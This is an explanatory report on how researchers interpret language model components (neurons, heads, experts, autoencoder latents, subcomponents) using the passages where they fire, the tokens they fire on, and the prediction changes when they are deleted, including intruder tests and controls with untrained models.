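# Interpreting language model components by where they fire and what deleting them changes

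## What a component is and what the three records contain

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining its internal parts. Even a small language model has thousands of these parts, and no one designs what each one does. Training adjusts them all together until the model predicts text well, so researchers have to find out what a part does by observation and experiment. One method uses three records: the passages in which the part is active, the exact words or symbols on which it is active, and the predictions that get worse when a researcher removes the part.

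### From a text to a probability for the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the standard architecture, does this. One small model, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, has four layers, 67 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens.

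That model first replaces each token with a list of 768 numbers. Every later stage adds to this list, and each layer does so twice. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream.

The first addition comes from the attention heads. The small model has six per layer. For the current position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions, so if a prediction depends on a word ten tokens back, at least one head has carried information about that word forward.

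The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the small model. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own input weights, sums them, and applies a fixed function that maps most negative values to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its fixed list of output weights by this activation and adds them to the residual stream.

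After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each vocabulary entry, its logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary

Each part adds its output to a running total, so Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token. It therefore makes sense to talk about removing one part, which drops its term from the sum. Later terms may also change, because later parts take the running total as their input.

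The loss at a position measures how well the model predicted the next token. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the text, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats. The small model's loss averages 2.71 nats per token on text outside its training set, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 15 for the correct token.

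A drop of one nat in a token's log-probability divides its probability by about 2.7, whatever the starting value. Falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and from 0.006 to 0.003 are both drops of 0.69 nats, although in the second case the token was already unlikely. A table of drops in nats is therefore easy to misread unless it also lists the probabilities.

### Kinds of component

In this report, a component is any part of a trained model that a researcher can observe and delete by itself. Neurons and attention heads are components built into the architecture. So are experts, the parallel blocks that some models have in place of a single feed-forward block, with a small trained router that sends each token to only a few of them.

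Researchers have to find the other kinds of component through further training, after the model exists. Latents are the units of a second, smaller network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units at a time. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict the activations of the next layer. Subcomponents are pieces of the model's own weight matrices. Each is a rank-one matrix, the product of a reading direction, which determines what input pattern activates it, and a writing direction, which determines what it adds when active. They are trained so that most of them can be deleted at any given position with little harm. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices inside their model's layers into subcomponents. About 10,000 were in use overall, and about 205 were in use at an average position.

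This extra work is worthwhile because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example of a neuron that activates on pictures of dice and pictures of poets. This is called polysemanticity. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties of the text than it has neurons or dimensions, so the properties have to share them.

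Properties can share a direction with little interference when they are rare. If two unrelated properties use opposite ends of one direction and each is present 1 percent of the time, then by Nanda's arithmetic the direction is useful about 2 percent of the time and the two clash only 0.01 percent of the time. Training a model to lower its average loss therefore favors sharing, even though a person trying to read the neuron then has to untangle unrelated properties, such as dice and poets.

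Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem. A single computation can also be spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues examined the matrices that set the attention weights in one layer of their model and found no subcomponent confined to a single head.

Learned components also have faults. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced the activations at one point in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The case against neurons may also be weaker than many researchers have assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They measured the neurons' activations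 inside the feed-forward block, whereas earlier comparisons had measured the block's output, and they used a better method of assigning credit. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, making the explanation as compact as one in latents. Polysemantic neurons may still be hard to label one at a time, but the result is a good reason not to treat any one kind of component as the correct one, and the three records work for all of them.

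### Firing and deletion

A component fires at a token position when its activity there exceeds a stated threshold. Its firing frequency is the share of positions in a corpus at which it fires. Both depend on the threshold and on how activity is measured. A neuron or a latent has one activation per position, but a head adds a list of numbers, so the researcher must choose how to reduce that list to a single number.

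Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures for subcomponents. Activation is how strongly the input matches the reading direction, and causal importance is a learned score from 0 to 1 that predicts whether the model needs the subcomponent at a given position. One of their subcomponents responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 12.7 on "do" and 19.1 on the first "like", and its causal importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its causal importance is 0. The subcomponent therefore fires on all three words if the activation threshold is 2, but only on the verbs if it is 5.

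The firing token is the token at the position where a component fires, and the firing context is the text around it. A researcher keeps both because only the context distinguishes the two occurrences of "like". A component can also fire on different tokens within a related context. *ICA Lens* (2026), which splits activations with an older statistical method called independent component analysis, follows a component with a financial label across a sentence about a bank. The component is active on several related tokens, whereas a detector for the word "bank" would spike once. A list of only its strongest tokens would therefore make the component look narrower than it is.

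The firing token is also easy to confuse with the next token. At each position, the model has already received the firing token and is predicting the one after it.

Deletion, which papers usually call ablation, means removing one component's contribution while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) implements it with a gate that multiplies the component's output by 1 or 0 at every position in the text before that output is added to the residual stream. No learned parameter changes. When the gate is 0, later layers don't receive the component's output, so the measured change includes any effect it would have had through those layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Researchers often use an average instead.

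The deletion effect is the resulting change in the next-token prediction, usually the fall in the log-probability of the token that actually follows:

deletion effect = ln p(intact model) − ln p(component deleted)

The effect of a deletion can be tiny when averaged over all text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes removing the position information that a group of heads adds to the residual stream. This is more than one component, but the procedure is the same. Loss rose by 0.0117 nats on average, which is about a 1 percent reduction in the probability of the right token. The increase was 0.028 nats for tokens inside numbers, 0.016 for the beginnings of words and 0.002 for punctuation, while loss fell slightly for continuations within a word. The breakdown suggests that the position information helps predict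 numbers and the beginnings of words, which a researcher could not have learned from the average.

### One complete record, for an invented component

The component in this example and all its numbers are made up. It is a neuron in the second layer of a small model, which a researcher has run over a corpus of one million token positions.

The neuron fires at 6,200 positions, a firing frequency of 0.62 percent. The firing contexts include "The treaty (signed in 1951) lapsed", "The enzyme (found in yeast) splits sugar" and the line of code "print(total)". The firing token is an opening round bracket in 5,760 cases and an opening square bracket in 310. The remaining 130 tokens have no evident pattern.

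The researcher then deletes the neuron, runs the same passages again and compares the predictions:

| Text so far | Token that follows | Probability, intact | Probability, neuron deleted | Deletion effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty ( | signed | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.00 |
| The treaty (signed in 1951 | ) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| The enzyme (found in yeast | ) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| print(total | ) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

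Deletion makes no measurable difference to closing square brackets.

The firing contexts show when the neuron is active: in asides and in code, where a bracket has just opened. The firing tokens show which token it is active on, nearly always the round bracket itself. Only the deletions show how the neuron affects the model's predictions, and the damage appears several tokens after the neuron fired. Deleting the neuron does not change the prediction of "signed" at all at the opening bracket, where the neuron is active. It does make the model worse at predicting the closing bracket, at a position where the neuron is inactive, because attention heads have carried the neuron's contribution forward.

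A reasonable first label would be "marks that a round bracket is open, mostly for use in prose". Deleting the neuron has only a small effect in code, which suggests that other components also mark open round brackets there, but the researcher would have to check this. The neuron also fires on square brackets, though nothing in this record shows that the model uses that firing.

Bushnaq and colleagues report a similar real case. Given "< u , v", their model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing angle bracket. Deleting one subcomponent in the last layer lowers that to 0.158, a loss of 1.24 nats. Deleting a different one in the layer before lowers it to 0.243, a loss of 0.81 nats. The lost probability goes to other closing symbols, such as the round bracket, so the two subcomponents seem to affect which bracket comes next more than whether one is due. A good deletion record therefore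 also lists the tokens that gain probability, since the drop for the correct token alone could not have shown this.

### Starting from the component

Bushnaq and colleagues chose a behaviour (closing an angle bracket) and found those two subcomponents by searching for the parts behind it, rather than by browsing. A circuit is the set of parts that together produce some behaviour, and most studies of circuits proceed in this way. In a well-known example from Nanda's glossary, the model is given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, and it completes the sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Arora and colleagues study the choice between a singular and a plural verb after subjects such as "The parents", and they measure the gap between the two verbs' logits. The task determines in advance which texts to use and which tokens to watch.

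In an open-ended interpretation, the investigator picks a component without a hypothesis about it and asks what it does on ordinary text. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding the roles of given components and finding components for given roles. Without a task, any of 50,277 tokens might gain or lose probability at any position, and the investigator has to find the pattern afterwards, which makes it easier to see one that is not there. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, therefore asks that the tokens behind a component's name have something in common and that the name fit the model's behaviour. He also wants the interpretation to name both what drives the component and what it produces, and Sharkey and colleagues likewise prefer descriptions that cover both.

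In return, the open-ended approach shows how the component behaves outside the task. After the prompt "The princess lost", for example, the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced one of the two main routes to that prediction through a subcomponent in the first layer, which appears to register on this prompt that the princess is female. Across the corpus, it fires on women's names and on passages about women. It also fires in various other contexts, many of them apparently scientific, that someone studying pronouns would have had no reason to examine.

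## Evidence from firing contexts: reading the passages where a component is active

The passages that Bushnaq and colleagues collected for that first-layer subcomponent revealed a mixture of women's names and scientific prose where it fires. Researchers usually collect such passages first, because doing so requires no hypothesis and no change to the model. But a reader can find a common theme in almost any page of passages, so how researchers collect and test them matters as much as how they read them.

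### Collecting the passages

A researcher runs a corpus through the model, records the component's activity at every token position, and keeps the positions where it exceeds the threshold. They then extract a window of text around each of these positions, mark the token where the component fired, choose some of the windows to display, and look for what those windows have in common.

The size of the corpus limits how rare a component can be and still be studied. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split weight matrices into rank-one pieces and collect up to 400 firings of each piece from 3.28 million tokens. A piece has to fire at about 1 position in 8,200 to reach 400, and they leave out any piece with fewer than five firings. Bushnaq and colleagues, in one of their counts, treat a subcomponent as in use if it fires once in a million positions. At that rate,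 3.28 million tokens would yield about three firings, too few to meet the five-firing minimum. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used 10 million tokens, which would yield about ten.

Cao and colleagues cut windows of 41 tokens centred on the firing, with 20 tokens on each side. The 20 on the right cannot have caused the firing, because the model reads from left to right. *ICA Lens* gives the example of a passage that mentions "first a bank" with counters and vaults and "then a bank" of earth beside a river. On the last "bank", several of the strongest components in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, still have financial labels. The model has not yet received the words about earth and the river, so these labels may look wrong only to someone who sees the whole sentence. The right half of a window is still worth printing because it shows what text tends to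 follow a firing, which hints at what the component might help predict.

A window can also omit the information needed to explain a firing. Bushnaq and colleagues found two subcomponents that tend to fire on the tokens just after the first token of a sequence, whatever those tokens are. Their automatic labelling missed this pattern, and someone reading windows would probably miss it too unless the display also gave each firing's position in its document.

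The threshold also has a large effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their subcomponents' passages became far more coherent when they ignored causal importances below 0.1. They chose that cutoff because rounding the smaller values down to zero left the decomposed model's performance essentially unchanged. This is a better reason than readability, because a researcher who raises the threshold until the passages look alike discards the evidence against the interpretation. A higher threshold does not always help, either. Cao and colleagues tried the same cutoff on subcomponents of larger models, and the passages remained nearly incoherent.

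Some components also need two thresholds. In independent component analysis, a component's score can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two sides can respond to different things. The annotators in *ICA Lens* therefore label each side separately. A single threshold on the score's absolute value would mix passages from both sides and obscure their separate patterns.

The choice of corpus can change the interpretation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from several corpora through BERT, a model that fills in missing words. For many neurons, the top sentences from one corpus shared an obvious theme, but those from another corpus shared a different one. A researcher using only one corpus would have been confident in whichever theme it showed. This happens partly because each corpus covers a narrow range of language. The same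 concern applies to newer work. Cao and colleagues take their passages from web pages for GPT-2, but for two larger models they use the Pile, a collection that also includes many other kinds of text. Differences between the contexts where a GPT-2 component fires and those where a larger model's component fires may therefore come partly from the texts.

### The strongest firings and the rest

Even a component that fires fairly rarely has too many firings to read. The invented bracket neuron in the previous section fired 6,200 times in a million positions. The usual shortcut is to sort the firings by strength and read the top of the list.

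Geva and colleagues (2021) made this approach influential with *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They took 160 feed-forward neurons from a 16-layer language model, collected the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked people to describe any recurring patterns. The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, so even a neuron's top passages rarely fit a single pattern. Patterns in the early layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while later layers had more patterns based on meaning.

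Of the bracket neuron's 6,200 firings, 310 were on square brackets and 130 were on tokens with no evident pattern. If all of these were weak, the 20 strongest firings would all be on round brackets, and the neuron would seem to fire on nothing else. A random sample of 20 firings has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one square bracket and about a 35 percent chance of including at least one of the tokens with no evident pattern. Random sampling is more representative, but 20 passages are too few to reveal a minor pattern reliably.

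A common compromise is to sample from each level of strength. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) did this for latents in a one-layer transformer, displaying passages from successive intervals of activation. One latent's strong firings were almost all on Arabic script, while its weak firings were more mixed. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) sampled 20 neurons at random from a small model trained on children's stories and printed passages at several levels of strength for each. One fired on loud noises and another on the moral at the end of a story. Such neurons are unusually easy to interpret, though, because training allowed only eight per layer to be active at a time. When a pattern is unclear, the annotators in *ICA Lens* also look at passages with scores near zero and on the opposite side of zero.

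Later measurements support this caution about top examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested written labels on a mixture of top and random passages and on random passages alone, where scores were significantly lower. Part of the drop comes from the test itself, because a latent that rarely fires leaves little to predict in a random passage. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* found that labels for transcoder latents kept more of their accuracy at low activations than labels for autoencoder latents did. A page of top examples is therefore a better guide to some components than to others, and a researcher cannot tell which from that page alone.

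### Detectors of a token and trackers of a passage

Two components can have similar top examples even if one fires because of the token at that position and the other because of something that has been true for the last several sentences. To distinguish these cases, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han) takes a passage in which a component responds strongly and runs the model on only the last token, then on the last two, and so on up to eleven. It records the length of the shortest ending on which the component is still among the 15 strongest and its score has the same sign. The average length over a component's strong firings, usually about 20, is its effective receptive field.

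A component in GPT-2's first layer labelled "after" has an effective receptive field of 1.0. It scores −22.4 on "after" in a sentence about going outside to play after finishing homework. Replacing "after" with "when" shrinks the score at that position to −1.0. Another component, several layers later, has a field of 3.2 and responds to the language of video games. It scores 16.4 on "by" in a sentence about a game where healers get overwhelmed by damage, but −0.3 on "by" in a matched sentence about an office where a team gets overwhelmed by its workload. Since the word is the same in both sentences, only the context explains the difference.

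In GPT-2 Small and two newer models with about 2 billion parameters each, early layers consist mostly of components that need only the token itself or a short phrase to fire. Later layers have more components that need longer context, although many token detectors remain. The components that need the most text are often most common in the middle layers. The measurement uses only strong firings, so it doesn't show what drives weak ones. It also gives the same value to a component that needs 12 tokens as to one that needs 200.

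Liu and Han also found that components whose scores contain rare, extreme values tend to need less context, with a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 depending on the model. They suggest that such components get better interpretability scores partly because the trigger is visible at the firing token or just before it. If so, a researcher who keeps only the components that are easy to read from short windows will keep too many token detectors and underestimate how much of the model depends on longer passages.

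A trace shows the difference within a single passage by plotting the component's score at every token, including those where the component does not fire. The financial component from the previous section stayed active from "bank" through "deposit", "check" and "cash". Another component in the same layer rises across "arrived at the library to study" and peaks near "to study". In a sentence about a bank, it also responds to stopping at a place and waiting in line to do something. The trace suggests that this component responds to something like going somewhere for a purpose, though a reader who saw only a window around its peak might take it for a detector of "study". Liu and Han treat traces as hypotheses and test them on new prompts, which is sensible because this interpretation rests on two sentences.

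Trackers also complicate sampling. A component that stays active for ten tokens in a row produces ten nearly identical windows, so a page of 20 firings could come from just a few documents. Taking at most one window from each document avoids this.

### The intruder test

A reader may see a theme in a set of passages even if the passages don't share one. The intruder test checks for this. A judge sees several passages in which a component fires and one in which it doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. The idea comes from 2009 research on topic models, in which people had to find the word that didn't belong in a list.

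Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapt the intruder test to latents. They divide a latent's firings into ten equal groups by strength (deciles) and take four passages from one decile. They then add an intruder, a passage in which other latents fire but this one does not. Each passage is 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens highlighted. In the intruder, they highlight about as many tokens at random, so that the judge can't find it by counting highlights.

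The 2026 protocol of Cao and colleagues keeps the four real passages and one intruder. The intruder is a passage in which a randomly chosen other component fires, with a firing frequency within 0.05 of the first component's. The order is random, and a language model with 70 billion parameters acts as the judge. Each component gets ten trials:

score = number of intruders correctly identified / 10

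Guessing gives an average of 0.2, since there are five passages.

The main advantage of the intruder test is that the judge never needs to name the pattern. In the older approach, one language model writes a label and another uses it to predict where the component fires, so a low score can mean either that the component is incoherent or that the label is bad. Paulo and Belrose add that some patterns may be easy to recognise but hard to describe. A component with such a pattern can still score well on the intruder test, although the test doesn't give the researcher a description.

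Matching the firing frequencies should prevent readers from spotting the intruder by frequency alone. A component that fires on nearly every line of code and one that fires rarely in news articles would produce obviously different passages, whatever the components do. The 2026 tolerance of 0.05 is loose, though, because it lets frequencies differ by 5 percentage points. In the GPT-2 decompositions, about 32 of 24,576 components fire at an average position, so the average component fires at only about 0.13 percent of positions. Under this tolerance, a component that fires at 0.1 percent of positions can have an intruder from one that fires at 5 percent.

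The score also depends on how different a component is from the others. If the intruder comes from a near-duplicate, the judge can't tell it apart from the other passages, and even a coherent component will score at chance. Individual components' scores are also noisy. With ten trials, a component with no pattern will score 0.4 or more about 12 percent of the time. The averages over 200 components that Cao and colleagues report are much more reliable.

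Paulo and Belrose tried the test themselves on 56 latents from the small model SmolLM2. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time with the strongest firings. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents in much the same order as the humans did (rank correlation 0.85), but tended to score them lower. Weaker models are less suitable as judges. One with 8 billion parameters found only 27 percent of the intruders. The human sample was small and the human judges were the paper's own authors, but their agreement with Claude makes it reasonable to use a strong language model to judge thousands of latents.

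The test also gives clearer evidence about weak firings than scoring labels does. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest, but it stayed well above chance. For the most coherent latents, accuracy stayed above 75 percent even for the weakest firings. Weak firings are therefore not just noise, at least in these autoencoders.

Passages that activate a latent weakly do differ from those that activate it strongly. In a variation of the test, all five passages activated the same latent, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. When a judge saw four of the strongest firings and one of the weakest, it found the odd one 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. If most latents switched on for a single property of the text, strong and weak passages should look alike and the judge should do no better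 than chance. With four weak passages and one strong one, accuracy fell to about 13 percent, below chance. The judge may have seen the strong passage as the clearest example of the pattern and rejected one of the vaguer ones instead.

Paulo and Belrose also compared whole passages using a small model that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. This method could barely distinguish levels of firing strength, except for the strongest firings. They suspect that the surrounding text is similar at every level and that most of the difference is in the token where the component fires. If so, a reader who attends only to each passage's subject will miss what separates strong firings from weak ones.

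### Coherent passages from untrained models

Coherence would be better evidence if it appeared only in models that had learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights. One random version was the model before any training. For the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back.

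The study scored each latent using a written label rather than the intruder test. A language model wrote the label from the latent's passages, and a judge used it to decide whether the highlighted tokens in other passages were ones on which the latent fires. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, the study gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so repeated words had different inputs. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the measure can be low when there is no structure to find.

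An autoencoder can still find structure in a random network because the network processes the same token in the same way each time. If "treaty" always enters as the same list of numbers, random weights will turn it into another list that is usually recognisable, and the autoencoder can learn a latent for it. Heap and colleagues also built small artificial examples in which random layers preserved the sparse structure of their input, and some in which the layers seemed to increase it, but they did not establish which effect explains the results in language models.

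Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens in its top passages. Latents in the random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models the spread increased in later layers. A latent can therefore have coherent top passages without any training if the pattern is a single word. Coherence is better evidence of learning when the passages share something that can't be found in any single token. The effective receptive field and the traces in *ICA Lens* are meant to detect this kind of dependence on several tokens, although *ICA Lens* did not compare its components with those of an untrained model.

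The result is also weaker in small models. Heap and colleagues found that random versions scored relatively poorly at 70 million parameters, and they note that Bricken and colleagues had distinguished trained from random one-layer models. They claim only that a high average label score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, not that there is nothing extra to find.

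*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, includes a partial reply. On a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, latents from the trained version did much better than those from a random version on most tests that use human-labelled data, such as finding a few latents that identify a topic. Their label scores were only slightly higher, which fits the original finding despite the different scoring method. On one test of targeted interventions, latents from the random version scored higher. A simple classifier applied directly to the activations reached 94 percent accuracy in the trained model and 84 percent in the random one, so some of the trained latents' advantage comes from the model itself and not from how well the autoencoder divided up its activations.

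Two papers suggest that the problem goes beyond Heap's setup. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also obtained high label scores from a random GPT-2, but the latents changed each time the autoencoder was retrained from a new random starting point. The paper proposes retraining in this way as an additional check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, they fixed the reading directions at random values, so training could adjust only each latent's threshold and writing direction. In others, they fixed the writing directions or kept them close to their random starting values. The partly random autoencoders reached a label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

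Together, these controls are a strong argument against treating readable passages as proof that a component is one of the model's own working parts. They are weaker evidence about the intruder test, which none of them used. But a latent that fires on a single word would probably pass that test easily in either a random or a trained model, because the same token would be highlighted in all four real passages.

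A component can fire in a clear pattern without being useful. A random transformer predicts text very badly, yet a researcher can collect passages where one of its latents fires, find a clear pattern, and write an accurate label for when it fires. In a trained model, a single component can also be active without being useful. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent can respond strongly to its input and still have no effect on the output, because later parts suppress its contribution. The bracket neuron's firing on square brackets also had no measurable effect on the closing ones, which a researcher could not have discovered by reading passages alone.

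## Evidence from firing tokens: what counts reveal and what they miss

A person can read perhaps 20 passages for a component, but a computer can count the tokens on which it fires across a whole corpus. The resulting list includes every firing above the threshold, weak or strong. However, it omits the text around each token, and the counts are easy to misread.

### Firing share, occurrence share and lift

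Two percentages describe how closely a component is tied to a token v:

firing share = firings on v / all firings of the component

occurrence share = firings on v / all occurrences of v in the corpus

Of the invented bracket neuron's 6,200 firings, 5,760 are on the opening round bracket, a firing share of 93 percent. We can't tell from this share how many opening round brackets the neuron misses. If the corpus contains 6,000 of them, the neuron fires on 96 percent, which is its occurrence share. If the corpus contains 30,000, the occurrence share is 19 percent, and something else in the text must determine which brackets the neuron fires on.

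A token can also have a high firing share just because it is common. Lift corrects for this:

lift = firing share / (occurrences of v / all token positions)

A component whose firings were scattered at random would have a lift of 1. Lift also equals the occurrence share divided by the component's firing frequency, so it can never exceed 1 divided by that frequency.

Take another invented component, which fires at 2,000 of a million positions:

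| Token | Occurrences | Firings | Firing share | Occurrence share | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 104 | 5.2% | 0.21% | 1.04 |
| of | 25,000 | 55 | 2.75% | 0.22% | 1.1 |
| plaintiff | 120 | 96 | 4.8% | 80% | 400 |
| escrow | 40 | 30 | 1.5% | 75% | 375 |
| affidavit | 1 | 1 | 0.05% | 100% | 500 |

The token "the" has the highest raw count, although the component fires on it no more often than chance would predict. Sorting by lift moves the legal words up, but it ranks "affidavit" first based on a single occurrence. If 10,000 vocabulary entries occurred once each, a component firing at random at this rate would fire on about 20 of them, each with a lift of 500. A researcher who sorts by lift therefore also needs to set a minimum count.

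In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) correct for both problems when they study experts. They group the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and compare the mix of clusters an expert receives with the average mix for its layer. Their score is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no clusters. They then subtract the score an expert would get from the same number of randomly drawn tokens.

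### Tokens that are not words

A vocabulary usually has separate entries for "bank" with a space before it, "bank" without one, and "Bank". A researcher can merge these before counting. Fragments of longer words are harder to handle, because a fragment in a list gives little hint of the words it came from.

One expert in OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, fires on whatever follows certain word beginnings, such as the "up" in "upholstered", the "off" in "Offenbach" and the "we" in "WeWork". Herbst and colleagues used a language model to write labels, and its label for this expert described firing on the ends of brand names, proper nouns and technical terms. On new passages, the label had an F1 score of only 0.38. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted firings that are real) with recall (the share of real firings that are predicted), and 1 is perfect.

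A misleading label can also score well. Another OLMoE expert fires on fragments such as "iy", "az" and "kin". Its label, which describes names from non-Western cultures, scored 0.88, but one of the passages where the expert fires most strongly is about a website called GuruFocus. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the expert responds to letter patterns that are also common in transliterated names.

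### What the component fires on and what it helps predict

A list of the tokens a component makes more likely to come next can look much like a list of the tokens it fires on. Herbst and colleagues compile both lists for each expert. For the first, they multiply the expert's output by the model's final matrix and keep the highest-scoring vocabulary entries. This shortcut, called the logit lens, leaves out everything that later layers do and is unreliable in early layers. Its results suggest what deleting the expert might change, but they can't replace the deletion test.

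For three OLMoE experts, the lists and specialization scores, using 5,000 clusters, are:

| Expert | Fires on | Promotes | Score, firing tokens | Score, promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | many symbols in LaTeX formulas, most strongly letters such as C and k | closing braces | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | "and", "of", "into" | "raid", "spell", "DR" | 0.102 | 0.417 |
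| Layer 9, expert 60 | name fragments such as "iy" | other fragments, such as "ahi" | 0.176 | 0.130 |

Expert 59 fires in passages about role-playing games and promotes their jargon, such as "DR" (damage reduction). It fires on "and" because a game term may follow, so its firing tokens alone make it look like a component for joining phrases. For expert 60, the fragment detector, the firing tokens are more distinctive than the promoted ones, so neither list is better in general.

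The next token doesn't determine which experts a model uses, either. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compared the experts a Qwen model used each time it was about to produce the same token, the end-of-message marker. The sets of experts grouped by the problem the model had been solving, with less than 5 percent leakage between problems.

### Latents for a single word

The idea that some components detect single tokens predates most of this work. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded only whether each feed-forward neuron fired in OPT, a family of models with up to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons detected one token or a short sequence of tokens. Their outputs promoted likely next tokens and removed information about the token that triggered them. Other neurons fired mainly according to position in the text, so a list of the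 tokens they fired on would show no pattern.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for the same kind of component among 3.9 million latents from six models. For each latent they took the 20 tokens with the highest activations and applied three rules:

- The second-highest activation is at least 30 percent below the highest.
- At least 60 percent of the 20 entries are the same token, ignoring capitals and leading spaces.
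- The token begins with a space, which excludes fragments from inside words.

In GPT-2 Small, 4,227 latents pass the first two rules and only 364 pass all three. Most of the sharply tuned latents therefore respond to pieces of words. The 364 are about 0.12 percent of the model's latents, and 331 of them are in the first layer. The paper reports 1.48 percent because it divides the count for all twelve layers by the number of latents in a single layer.

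These rules use only the strongest activations, so they don't measure the share of a word's occurrences on which its latent fires, and a latent that doesn't fire on most of them could still pass. "Single-token" is also a loose description, because the latent for "Parks" has "parking" and "Recreation" among its top tokens.

Most words with their own latents have middling frequency. In GPT-2 Small's first layer, 66.5 percent of single-token latents correspond to tokens ranked 1,000 to 10,000 by frequency, compared with 26.7 percent of the other latents, which the paper calls polysemantic. Only 5.7 percent correspond to the 1,000 most common tokens, compared with 20.4 percent of the others. Cho and colleagues suggest that rare words have to share latents, while the model handles very common words mostly through context. This is plausible, but the comparison group includes thousands of latents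 that failed only because their token was a fragment, so the third rule may account for part of the difference.

### Deleting single-word latents

For the deletions, Cho and colleagues found these latents with a different method, because the first had found almost none in one family of autoencoders. They chose latents whose writing direction points unusually clearly toward a single token's embedding, the list of numbers the model first uses to represent that token. They then subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it fired and measured the change in the logit of its own token.

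If a latent fires on "triangle", this measures how strongly the model predicts a second "triangle" right after the first. The deletion effect defined earlier instead concerns the token that actually follows. If deleting the latent weakens the prediction of a second "triangle", that shows the latent contributes information about the word, but not that the model needs the latent to predict the rest of the sentence.

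Cho and colleagues compared each single-token latent with five controls, chosen at random from latents in the same autoencoder that were not single-token and whose average activation was within a factor of two of its own. They deleted the controls at the same positions and measured the same token's logit. In 178 of 208 layers, deleting the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the controls.

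However, the falls are often tiny. For Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, Google's set of autoencoders, the median fall was 0.0024, which changes the token's odds by about a quarter of 1 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B with another set, LlamaScope, it was 0.37. The medians for the controls were 0.00006 and 0.0012 respectively, so the two groups clearly differ. But a significant result in a layer is weak evidence of how much the model depends on a typical latent there.

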